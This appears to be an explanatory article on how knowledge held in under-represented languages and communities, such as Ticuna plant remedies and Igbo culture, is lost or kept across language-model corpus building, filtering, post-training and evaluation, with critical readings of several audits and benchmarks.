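# Including excluded knowledge in language-model training data and feedback: methods and limits

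## How knowledge enters a language model and how it is left out

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it first on a very large collection of text, called a corpus, and then on examples and judgments of good answers. Most of this material comes from a few languages and societies. Developers build many corpora from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. English accounts for 44% of the archive and Hindi, the language of about 7.5% of the world's people, for 0.2%, according to an Aeon essay excerpted in beSpacific's *Holes in the web*.

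Excluded knowledge is knowledge that a language community or tradition holds but that is absent from, rare in, or removed from the data a model learns from. An under-represented language has far less usable digital text or speech than its number of speakers would suggest. The two often occur together, but knowledge can also be lost from English text, and a language may have plenty of online text that contains little of what its speakers know.

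Much of what people know about medicinal plants can be confined to a single language. In 2021 the biologists Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte matched records of medicinal plants in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea with the Indigenous languages of the people who use them. They found that more than 75% of 12,495 plant uses were known in only one language. Ticuna, which about 50,000 people speak in the Brazilian Amazon, has more than 150 of these unique uses, according to *A neglected threat to ethnobotany*, an article about the study in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

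These figures describe people and their languages. Cámara-Leret and Bascompte did not test any language model, and a remedy that only Ticuna speakers use may well appear in a training corpus, for instance in an English botanical paper. The 75% figure is also uncertain, and could be too low or too high. The study sorted remedies into 20 broad categories, such as the digestive system or dental health, so two peoples who use one plant for different stomach complaints count as sharing a use, which makes unique knowledge look rarer than it is. Patchy fieldwork makes it look more common, because a use seems unique when nobody has asked the neighbouring peoples. *The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026), a follow-up covering the whole Amazon basin, found that 74% of plant uses of all kinds were each tied to a single culture, but five cultures supplied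 47% of the reports and half of the region's Indigenous groups were missing from the literature.

### From web page to answer

Building a corpus begins with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves copies. In the next step, language identification, software labels each page or line with a language and a confidence score, and developers drop whatever scores below a cut-off. The losses at this point can be large even in English. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) describes an open search model whose developers required at least 50% confidence in the language label and applied more than 30 kinds of check, including checks for stray characters and odd word frequencies. They kept 665 million of 1.4 billion pairs of queries and documents.

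Developers also use filters, which are word lists or classifiers, to remove text they consider harmful or low in quality. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four of these filters. One removes any text that contains a word from a list of sexual vocabulary, whatever the context. Another is a classifier that gives each passage a toxicity score and removes those that score above a threshold.

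Software then cuts the remaining text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pretraining starts. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the right token slightly more probable. No step stores facts individually, so whatever the model holds about a plant comes from these adjustments. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of more specialised text, then training on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of document the model can take in.

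A model at this point continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training changes that in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the earlier OLMo 2, describes a typical order. Training on example answers comes first and works much like pretraining, except that the model is trained to predict only the answer's tokens. Training on preference data comes next. These data record which of several candidate answers a person, or a model standing in for one, judged better. Some developers use them to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much a person would like an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method in the OLMo 2 study, needs no reward model because it trains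 the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Reasoning training is the last stage. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes those that pass more probable, with a small penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The OLMo 2 study used mathematics problems and instructions, choosing ones where a program can check that the model followed them or answered correctly. A plant remedy could enter this stage only if someone had first written a question about it with a checkable answer.

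Annotators who rank outputs during post-training shape the values a model learns, but project managers and paying clients often choose the values the annotators apply (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*).

Knowledge can also enter after training, through retrieval. A search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The model's weights don't change, so whoever keeps the documents can correct or withdraw them. Ziems and colleagues mention community knowledge banks as one source. But the search system is usually a trained model too, and it may have to match a question in one language to a document in another.

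### Six ways of being left out

A hypothetical Ticuna healer treats a stomach complaint with the bark of a tree, a use known only to Ticuna speakers. Cámara-Leret and Bascompte counted real cases of this kind. Someone asks a language model about the tree, and the answer doesn't mention the remedy. This omission could have come about in at least six different ways.

Perhaps nobody ever wrote the remedy down. The 12,495 remedies counted in 2021 had all left some record, so this one would not be among them. Recording it would take fieldwork, if the community wants that. For example, *Ethnobotanical inventory of medicinal plants used by Cashinahua (Huni Kuin) herbalists* documents 467 kinds of medicinal plant in the Peruvian Amazon, including 79 species for which the researchers found no earlier record of medicinal use. A native speaker transcribed the recordings in Hantxa Kuin, the community's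 language, and the team gave the herbalists a printed copy of the compilation in 2018.

A remedy may be left out because it is recorded only in print. Cámara-Leret and colleagues drew on 700 references published between 1504 and 2023, which are so scattered that the communities they describe have trouble getting access to them. To include a remedy from an undigitised monograph, someone has to scan the book and run text recognition that can handle the letters and accents of Ticuna spelling, but nobody needs to interview the healer again.

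A remedy can also be described online where no crawler reaches it. Crawlers follow links, so they tend to miss pages behind a login and database records that appear only after a visitor fills in a search box. Developers can get such a collection from its holder and add it directly to the training data. If the holder has blocked crawlers on purpose, developers should ask for permission.

Later processing can discard a page that the crawler has saved. Language identification can only return languages on its list, so if Ticuna is not among them, a Ticuna page gets another language's label or a confidence score below the cut-off. An English description of a remedy may be removed because it names body parts. Earlier research cited by Stranisci and colleagues found that word lists removed harmless mentions of them. In Stranisci and colleagues' own test, human annotators would have kept 88.5% of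 the text that filters flagged. However, the annotators were two linguistics students judging 500 English sentences, which the researchers had chosen to over-represent disagreement between systems. The figure therefore cannot serve as an error rate for filters in general, still less for filters on Ticuna. The fixes are technical and fairly inexpensive. Developers can train language identification on Ticuna samples and have speakers check what the filters remove. They can also store each filter's result beside the text instead of deleting the text, as the *DenseOn with the LateOn* team did, so that later users can change the threshold.

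Suppose the page is still in the data after all this and is 1,000 tokens long. In a pretraining run of 5.9 trillion tokens, it makes up one part in 5.9 billion, so other text far outweighs it. The usual remedies are upsampling, which means showing the model a small source more often than its size would dictate, and moving the page to a later, smaller training stage. In 100 billion tokens of midtraining, its share is 59 times larger, or one part in 100 million, and repeating it ten times there raises that to one in ten million. Whether the model learns the page probably depends on more than its share. A page about a tree with a rare name and no other coverage has little competition, while a page about a well-known timber species competes with thousands of others that push the model toward different predictions. Retrieval avoids this competition if the search system finds the page.

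Finally, the model may have learned the remedy and still not express it. It might give the remedy when asked in Ticuna but not in Portuguese. Raters in post-training might have preferred answers that send every patient to a doctor, or a guardrail, a separate model that screens questions and answers for harm, might block the reply. Better example answers, preference data from people who can recognise a correct answer, or a change to the guardrail would help with these problems, but more Ticuna text would do little.

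A poor answer looks much the same to the user in all six cases. If a model's makers release its training text, as Olmo 3's do, a researcher can search it for the page and rule out some of the cases. The training text of most commercial models cannot be searched this way, so choosing a remedy for them involves a good deal of guessing.

### Language, knowledge and values

Whether a model can use a language, whether it has the knowledge people hold in that language, and whether its answers reflect those people's values are separate questions. If a developer machine-translated a million English web pages into Ticuna and trained a model on them, the model might write passable Ticuna and explain aspirin in it, but have no information about the bark remedy. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) warns that machine translation, a cheap source of text for languages with little data, may produce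 text that is imprecise and lacks cultural understanding. Conversely, a model trained on English botanical papers could describe the remedy correctly but be unable to write a sentence in Ticuna.

A model can reproduce a community's language and knowledge accurately without following its values. Suppose, in the same invented case, that Ticuna speakers hold that only an apprentice should learn how the healer prepares the bark. A model might write good Ticuna and have the recipe exactly right, yet give it to any stranger who asks. More text about the bark would not correct this. Researchers use the term cultural alignment for how closely a model's answers match the values or practices that a given population reports. Measuring it requires evidence from that population, which a vocabulary test or a botany quiz does not supply.

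A model can handle some forms of a language worse than others. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) found that mBERT, an older multilingual model that processes Bengali, dismisses, conflates or distorts Bengali dialects and styles. Testing a model only on a language's standard written form can therefore miss failures on the way many people speak.

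People can also lose knowledge while keeping the words for it. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* found that in villages of southern Italy, people first stop gathering a plant, then lose detailed knowledge of how to use it. The name lasts longest, in the speech of the oldest residents. A model trained on a dictionary from such a village would learn names for plants that people there no longer used. Knowledge can also outlive a language. The linguist Wilmar D'Angelis told Pesquisa FAPESP that some Indigenous peoples kept much ancestral knowledge after giving up their ancestral language because their practices continued. Still, language and knowledge are often closely linked. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* reported tests of students in which skill in the Indigenous language closely predicted knowledge of birds and plant uses. Most of the local names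 have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, the country's common language, so it is hard to bring the knowledge into a model through translation alone.

### What epistemic injustice adds

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, raises the question of why the data are missing. Without that question, the problems described so far could look like a shortage that more data would fix.

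*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) defines testimonial injustice as a hearer giving a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants because of prejudice. Fricker's main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a Black defendant whose disabled arm shows that he could not have inflicted the injuries. An innocent error about a speaker is not testimonial injustice, as when a philosopher discounts a fellow ethicist's view after mistaking him for a medical doctor because a website lists him under medicine.

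Hermeneutical injustice concerns being understood. In the 2023 *Think Interview* with Stephen Law, Fricker describes groups whose social position keeps them from contributing their share to the concepts everyone in a society can use. Members of such a group may lack words for their own experiences, or they may have long had words that the employer or police officer they need to convince lacks.

Several writers have applied both ideas to language models. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) calls it testimonial injustice when models downrank, mistranslate or fail to recognise contributions in non-dominant languages, and hermeneutical injustice when a language's training data lack the words for a community's concepts. This stretches the terms, since a mistranslation may be an innocent error in Fricker's sense, and Fricker (2017), in *Evolving concepts of epistemic injustice*, asks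 for them to be used strictly. That essay separates discriminatory epistemic injustice, which covers the testimonial and hermeneutical kinds, from distributive epistemic injustice, where someone gets less than a fair share of a good such as education or information. Much of what people call bias in training data fits the distributive description better. For example, *Equity Bias* (2026) cites diagnostic tools that misdiagnosed women with liver disease at twice the rate of men because the data were mostly male. The error rate doesn't show whether prejudice caused that imbalance.

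A case that Fricker takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson fits more closely. A court keeps a list of expert witnesses but nobody updates it, so the same white men testify year after year. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, and nobody disbelieves the missing experts, because nobody asks them. Fricker calls this pre-emptive testimonial injustice. A list of trusted sources for a corpus, or a pool of annotators, can become outdated in the same way.

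The right fix for the missing Ticuna remedy depends on why it is missing. Fetching the only page about it is enough if the crawler missed that page because a server was down that day. But if the people who compile medical sources never thought to consult a healer, adding the page fills only one gap, and the next remedy will be missing for the same reason, so part of the repair is to change who gets consulted.

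Fricker's hermeneutical concept applies more narrowly because it concerns making an experience intelligible to others, rather than recording facts such as a remedy. It begins to apply when a healer's account of an illness reaches the data only in someone else's categories. The Matsigenka of Peru, for example, bathe babies with certain plants to protect them from the spirits of hunted animals. If these plants were listed under a heading such as "digestive system" or "dental health", their names could enter a corpus without the reason the Matsigenka use them.

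## Audits of what training data lacks and where it is lost

Researchers audit training data by counting the pages in each language, comparing a corpus before and after filtering, or asking people to label a sample by hand. They can then find the step in corpus building where material was lost, which is hard to do from a finished model's wrong answer.

### Counting pages in Common Crawl

For each crawl, Common Crawl publishes the share of web pages in each language, based on the main language that a program called CLD2 detects on each page. In the August 2026 crawl, 122 language codes each had less than 0.1% of the pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated tabulation of the official figures. Gujarati, with about 65.5 million native speakers, had 0.0127% of the pages. Its speakers are about 0.8% of the world's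 population, so its share of pages is roughly a sixtieth of its share of people. Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers, had 0.0046%. Keenable estimates that the 122 languages have 1.7 billion native speakers in total, but this figure is very rough because it found sources for the speaker numbers of only seven.

These shares count pages, so a one-paragraph notice counts as much as a book chapter. They also depend on CLD2, which recognises 160 languages, according to Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation. More than 7,400 other languages are not on its list, so a language missing from the statistics could be missing from the web, from the crawl or only from that list.

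Surveys disagree about how much of the web is in each language. W3Techs, a web survey company, found English on 49.5% of sites in August 2026, not far from the 44% that the Aeon essay gave for Common Crawl. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, from an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, uses another method and puts English at only 20% of web pages, Chinese at 19% and Hindi at 3.8%. The Hindi figure is about 19 times the 0.2% reported for Common Crawl. But among the million most visited sites, OBDILCI puts Chinese at only 2.8% and Hindi at 0.75%. If these estimates are right, a lot of Hindi and Chinese text is on less popular sites, where a crawler that favours well-linked pages would tend to miss it.

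In that case, better crawling would recover text that people have already written. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English, and since October 2024 it has asked volunteers for web addresses in other languages. Vaughan reported more than 4,700 new addresses from 67 people. That is tiny compared with a crawl of billions of pages, but the crawler can follow links from each address to find more.

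### Speakers and digital presence

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* compares the strength of 7,613 languages in daily life with their presence online. Its measure of strength, vitality, combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating from 0 for an international language to 10 for an extinct one. The rating reflects whether parents pass the language on and institutions use it. The measure of digital presence combines five counts: pages in Common Crawl, Wikipedia articles, datasets and models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and entries in a catalogue of language archives. A statistical procedure reduces each set of figures to one standardised score.

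The study sorts the languages into four groups by their strength in daily life and online. "Strongholds" (33%) score high on both measures, and "Fading Voices" (36%) score low on both. "Digital Echoes" (6%) have more presence online than in daily life. "Invisible Giants" (27%, about 2,000 languages) are strong in daily life but weak online. The study contrasts Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little digital text, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a large digital presence.

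The 27% figure for Invisible Giants can include fairly small languages. The paper's abstract describes them as languages with millions of speakers, but the method sets no minimum number of speakers. A language qualifies if it scores above the median for vitality and below the median for digital presence. Later, the paper says that the 2,000 languages have millions of speakers "collectively", which is a much weaker claim.

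The percentages also add up to 102% and don't fit the stated method. No more than half of the languages can score above the median for vitality, yet Strongholds and Invisible Giants together make up 60%. The real cut-off may have been zero on the standardised scale, where the dividing lines fall in the study's charts. With a different cut-off, many languages would change groups.

The Common Crawl counts, which date from November 2023, are another weakness. The study labelled pages by language with fastText and CLD3, which recognise only a small fraction of the 7,613 languages, so most languages score zero regardless of what their speakers have put online. The study also leaves out private messages, a stated limitation, although developers do not normally train on those.

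The Gujarati and Amharic figures also show that a language can have many speakers and very little text online, so this broad finding does not depend on these details. The study's map shows most of Africa under-represented and most of Europe over-represented, which the study attributes to hierarchies that began under colonial rule. Differences in income, internet access and the language of schooling could produce a similar map, and colonial history shaped some of those as well. Data from a single point in time cannot separate these causes.

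A high count can also mislead, as it does for the Digital Echoes. Clergy, scholars or a programme to digitise old books can produce plenty of text in a language that few people still speak at home. A model trained on this text might learn the liturgy but very little of what the last fluent speakers know about farming.

### When existing text gets the wrong label

Developers who build an Amharic corpus collect the pages that software has labelled as Amharic, so they never see Amharic pages that it has labelled as something else. Those pages may become noise in another language's corpus.

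Closely related languages are easy to confuse. In *Doubt about supported languages in CC*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, García Romero (2023) asked why the archive recognised only 160 languages. A respondent described a small test in which CLD2, a language detector, labelled a passage Bosnian when it was in Latin letters and Serbian when it was in Cyrillic. Serbian speakers use both alphabets, so a Serbian corpus built from these labels could lose much of what they write in Latin letters.

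*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors happen on real web text. More than 80 volunteers read pages in languages they spoke and highlighted the parts in each language. Most of the pages came from Common Crawl. After cleaning, the collection had 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, but only 78 varieties had at least 100 lines, and four had just one.

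The team then ran eight labelling tools on these lines and on five other test collections, including FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. A high score for Amharic means that most lines labelled Amharic are in Amharic and most Amharic lines get that label. Each language counts equally in the average.

| Tool | F1 on translated sentences (FLORES+) | F1 on web lines (CommonLID) | CommonLID languages the tool recognises |
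|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 |

Each tool's average covers only the languages it recognises, so CLD2's lead on web lines partly reflects a shorter and probably easier list. If languages a tool doesn't recognise count as zero, GlotLID leads with 60.4 and CLD2 falls to 49.5.

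GlotLID's drop from 96.5 to 68.6 is probably due to its training data. For many small languages, the only text available to train a labelling tool is the Bible or other religious writing. GlotLID scored 93.0 on Bible verses, but a forum post or recipe in the same language looks quite different. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite earlier work showing that GlotLID tends to pick out religious text when it sorts mixed web pages. This bias matters as much for excluded knowledge as the amount of text lost, because a corpus could include a language and still lack most of what its speakers write about food, work or medicine.

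General-purpose language models did no better than the specialised tools. The team pooled its six test collections, drew about 15,000 samples and asked four OpenAI models to identify the language of each. GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced, scored 91.8 on 76 widely supported languages, compared with 93.5 for GlotLID. The gap was much wider for African languages, where GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6. These scores do not measure performance on web text alone, and much of the pooled text resembles GlotLID's training data.

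Even a low error rate in language identification can also fill a rare language's corpus with text in other languages. Suppose a crawl contains a billion pages and a language has the same share as Amharic, 0.0046%, or 46,000 pages. On the pooled tests, GlotLID wrongly gave any one language's label to an average of 0.006% of the text in other languages. At that rate, it would add 60,000 wrong pages, and more than half of the resulting corpus would be in other languages. The actual rate would depend on the language, and Amharic's distinctive script should make it easier to identify than most. A developer who samples such a corpus and finds it mostly wrong may reasonably discard all of it, including the correctly labelled pages.

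CommonLID probably overstates how well the tools work. The team had to use existing tools to find pages for the volunteers, because a random sample of the web would contain almost nothing in most of these languages. Pages that every tool missed were therefore left out of the test, and some volunteers had very few pages to work on for the same reason. Only 12.9% of the lines had more than one annotator, but annotators disagreed on just 3.2% of those, and more than half of the disagreements were over which kind of Arabic a line was in.

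### Word lists and quality filters

Filters can still remove text that has the right label. The best-known early finding concerns C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from Common Crawl. They removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that this removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. In its grammar, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. Many developers have since replaced word lists with trained classifiers, so the C4 result doesn't show what current filters remove.

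In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 open corpora and 16 newer filters. They used a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles the English of Black or white Twitter users. It labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American Language in most of the corpora, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. C4 exists both with and without its word-list filter. The filter cut the number of these documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the corpus as a whole shrank by about 8%.

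The classifier was often wrong, though. Three native speakers of African American Language, all trained in linguistics, checked 1,054 of the C4 texts it had picked out. They saw features of the variety in 45% of the texts the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Part of the 37% loss may therefore be spam that few people would want in a corpus.

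The native speakers also judged that 51% of the text with these features in the filtered version of C4 was unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of that text did not seem to be human writing, and the rest included text from company accounts imitating the style to sell things. About 12% of the documents that the classifier had picked out of filtered C4 shared phrases with hip-hop lyrics. More text like this could teach a model to imitate a caricature, so the number of documents is a poor guide to whether a community's speech is well represented.

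In the test of newer filters, 13 of the 16 were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language. But the texts came from the same classifier, and only from the range above 0.8, where the native speakers had agreed with it least. The African American Language texts were also shorter, averaging 510 against 785, and length may affect a quality filter. In a second test, which used texts from known sources, eleven filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than either tweets or song lyrics. That is encouraging for everyday speech, but few such transcripts are online, so the choice of sources may affect the final corpus more than the filter does.

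Developers have a practical reason to prefer text with little local content. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, rated web pages on a six-level scale from highly local, such as regional news and culturally specific practices, to completely universal, such as mathematics. Small models trained on only the most universal pages did better on tests of reasoning and coding than models trained on unfiltered pages from the same quality tier, but slightly worse on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in English on subjects that include law and history.

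A team that judges its filters by benchmark scores would see a clear gain and a small loss. The true loss could be larger, because MMLU has no questions about most of the local practices that the filter removes. Varshney and colleagues suggest also using the same ratings on pages in languages other than English, to find local knowledge that English sources lack.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

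Stranisci and colleagues audited filters and three guardrails. Their annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. One sentence they wanted to keep described how doctors scrape and examine warts. A toxicity classifier from Dolma, an open corpus, had flagged it, and removing it would lose medical information.

The two students who judged the 500 sentences agreed on 85% of them. Because both kept most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two other readers might have kept a noticeably different percentage, but even a shift of twenty points would mean keeping most of the flagged sentences.

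The audit's most striking result is that a list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America or its people. Two guardrails, Llama-Guard and Qwen3Guard, flagged 95.9% and 98.7%. Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates from 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The rates therefore exclude text that no filter would flag, such as an ordinary sentence about Honduran coffee, and do not mean that filters remove nearly everything about the region.

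Even among flagged sentences, 99.3% is suspiciously high for Central America. The same list flagged 64.7% of those that mentioned Northern America and 46.4% of those that mentioned Western Europe. The audit does not report how many of the sentences mentioned Central America, but there must have been at least 400, because a list of slurs flagged 0.2% of them and even one sentence in a smaller group would round to a higher percentage. The group could still consist largely of copies.

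One of the audit's examples is an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, the kind of text that a site can repeat on hundreds of pages with only the city changed. A few hundred copies of one advertisement would produce nearly unanimous flags. Because the text would be sexual but not hostile, they would also explain why Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1% of the group and HateBERT, which detects abusive language, flagged 0.4%. The audit's margins of error for these rates assume that sentences are independent, so they would not reveal this repetition. Checking for it would require removing the duplicates and reading the remaining text.

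The differences by gender are smaller and are based on much larger groups. The list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. These rates, too, cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are better evidence of which filters flag sentences about which groups than of how much text about each group is removed overall.

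Two of the guardrails agreed moderately with the list of sexual terms (kappa of about 0.50). The same kind of text could therefore be filtered out of the training data and also blocked by a guardrail when it appears in an answer. However, the audit gave the guardrails isolated web sentences as if users had typed them, and guardrails may behave differently in a real conversation. One of them also flagged as toxic or demeaning 2,948 sentences that all four filters had let through, so switching the filters off would have drawbacks too.

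### Cultural content after pretraining

Most audits cover only the pretraining corpus. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) also covers the data for later training stages. The researchers used a language model, Cohere's Command A, to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets by whether they had cultural content, and by subject, task and any place they concerned. Cultural content included factual knowledge, social norms, preferences, stereotypes and a general category that covered food, holidays and names. The table shows the four datasets that represent the main training stages. The shares for mathematics are calculated from the paper's counts for each subject.

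| Stage | Dataset | Items tagged | Mathematics | Culturally marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | under 0.1% | 65.0% |
| Example answers | Dolci Instruct | 1.51 million | 42% | 12.1% |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | 61,900 | 4% | 17.9% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 89% | 0.8% |

The overall share of data with cultural content rises between example answers and preference data, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from stage to stage. The rise is probably due to mathematics problems, which rarely have cultural content and make up 42% of the example answers but only 4% of the preference data. Within seven of the 11 subject areas, including the humanities and social sciences, the share is lower in the preference data than in the example answers. The reasoning data is nearly nine-tenths mathematics, so its very low share is also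 unsurprising.

The 65% figure for pretraining needs more caution. The team sampled 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, so English makes up only about 12% of the sample, and the mix in the full corpus is very different. The tagging method also favours a high figure for pretraining. Command A tagged whole documents from the pretraining corpus but only the prompts from later datasets, and a long web page is far more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. The four datasets also come from different makers, so the table does not track any one model's data.

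Annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. The team asked three annotators per language to tag a subset and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha for the cultural tags ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, below the 0.67 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement between Command A and the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Tags for place were much more reliable in most languages.

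The categories are also very broad. One example of "general culture" is a request to translate a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese. Command A labeled nearly 95% of all translation tasks as cultural, although a translation request may contain no community knowledge.

With this much noise, the difference between 12% and 18% means little. The fall from 65% to under 1% is too large to be a tagging error, although sampling evenly and tagging whole documents probably exaggerate it. Other post-training datasets contain more cultural content. The share was 68% in the Aya Dataset and 50% in PRISM, which a wide range of contributors helped create. It was 24% in chats with AI models that users had donated, twice the share in the example answers.

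Adding languages to a dataset brought in more places but soon stopped raising the overall share of cultural content. How much a language adds also depends on where its text comes from. In the Amharic sample, 73% of the cultural items linked to a place concerned Ethiopia. In the Spanish sample, 32% concerned Spain and only 13% concerned Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice Spain's population. Only one South American country and one African country were among the 50 most frequent places in the pretraining sample. A developer could have plenty of Spanish text but little about Bolivia.

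### A training test with cultural tags

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether their tags could improve a model. They translated 50,000 English prompts from the example-answer dataset into 66 other languages, which gave 3.1 million examples. About 15% of these had a cultural tag.

The first experiment took Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model that had already been post-trained, and trained it further on the cultural examples alone. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge what is socially acceptable in different countries. It fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, which asks about everyday life in different cultures, and by 5 points on school mathematics.

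In the second experiment, they started from the base model, before any post-training, and used all 3.1 million examples. They trained one copy on the plain text and another on text with the tags attached to the prompts and answers. They removed some tags at random so that the model would not depend on them. The tagged version scored 73.4 on NormAd, against 65.4 for the plain one, and 47.3 against 41.3 on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. It did slightly worse on BLEnD, at 29.0 against 30.0.

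This pattern makes sense because tags can help a model recognise that a question is about manners in a particular country and draw on what it has already learned, but they do not add facts. Translating English prompts adds few facts either, so there is no reason to expect a better score on everyday knowledge. The experiment also used tags for subject, task, place and language, so it can't show that the cultural tags produced the gains. It covers only one small model.

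### What a model learned and what closed corpora contain

An audit can show that a document is in a corpus without showing that a model learned from it. Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much cultural data a model needs, or how much of what it learns in pretraining it forgets during later stages. The fall in cultural content after pretraining would do the most harm if models forgot a great deal in those stages, but Sahu and colleagues' tagging cannot measure forgetting.

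A low count does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The model may have been trained on mislabelled pages as part of another language's corpus, and a fact rare in Gujarati text may be common in English.

Audits also depend on access to the data. Deas and colleagues could not examine the corpora behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, so they included open corpora that try to reproduce commercial ones. Such copies can approximate what a company takes from the public web, but they do not include the books it has licensed, the example answers it has paid people to write or the text it has generated with its own models. A company may have filled a gap found in Common Crawl, or its private filters may have widened it, and outside researchers cannot tell which from the public data.

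## Tests of what existing models know, say and withhold

Researchers who cannot see a company's training data can still question the finished model. A wrong answer shows what a user would get but not what caused it. A test reveals more about causes if it compares, for example, a model's answers in two languages, a model before and after further training, or people who write with and without a model's help.

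### Recognising an answer and explaining it

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, so many tests of cultural knowledge rely on them. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, compared them with open questions. Igbo is a language of southern Nigeria with about 30 million speakers. The team wrote 296 questions based on community sources, and native speakers checked each one. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Each question has a multiple-choice version with four options and an open version that the model answers in two to four sentences. Both versions exist in English and Igbo.

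The team tested eight models, and an Igbo linguist marked their open answers to 59 of the questions. On these 59, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation 26.0% of the time. GPT-4o mini scored 87.0% for its choices and 2.3% for its explanations, and none of the other six got more than 4.5% of its explanations fully right.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% on the English multiple-choice questions, and AfriqueQwen 14B, which its developers trained for African languages, scored 99.5%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so luck doesn't explain these scores, but the wrong options may have been too easy to spot. For instance, one Igbo proverb teaches that people share resources through the extended family first and the nuclear family second. One of the wrong options calls for strictly equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism",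 which a reader who knew nothing about the Igbo could probably rule out. Scores this high can't distinguish a model that knows the culture from one that is good at eliminating options.

Only one linguist marked the answers to the open questions and may have been too harsh, and there is no way to tell how far a second marker would have agreed. The linguist scored each answer separately for accuracy and richness, and the two scores were identical for all 1,415 answers. An accurate answer can lack richness, so some of the scores should have differed if the linguist had judged the two qualities separately. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer cannot be rich, but this doesn't explain the identical scores for accurate answers. A more generous marker would probably raise the percentages without closing a gap as wide as 87% against 2%.

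Comparing languages helps to separate skill in Igbo from knowledge of Igbo culture. Most of the eight models seem to have had little knowledge of Igbo culture in either language. On open-ended questions, accuracy for six of them did not change significantly between English prompts and prompts that mixed English and Igbo, because it was already very low in English. The quality of the writing did fall significantly for five models. On multiple choice, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% when the whole prompt was in Igbo, which on its own would suggest that it had the knowledge but could not use it in Igbo.

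Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, with an average accuracy score that rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 in Igbo. Testing it only in English would have underestimated its knowledge.

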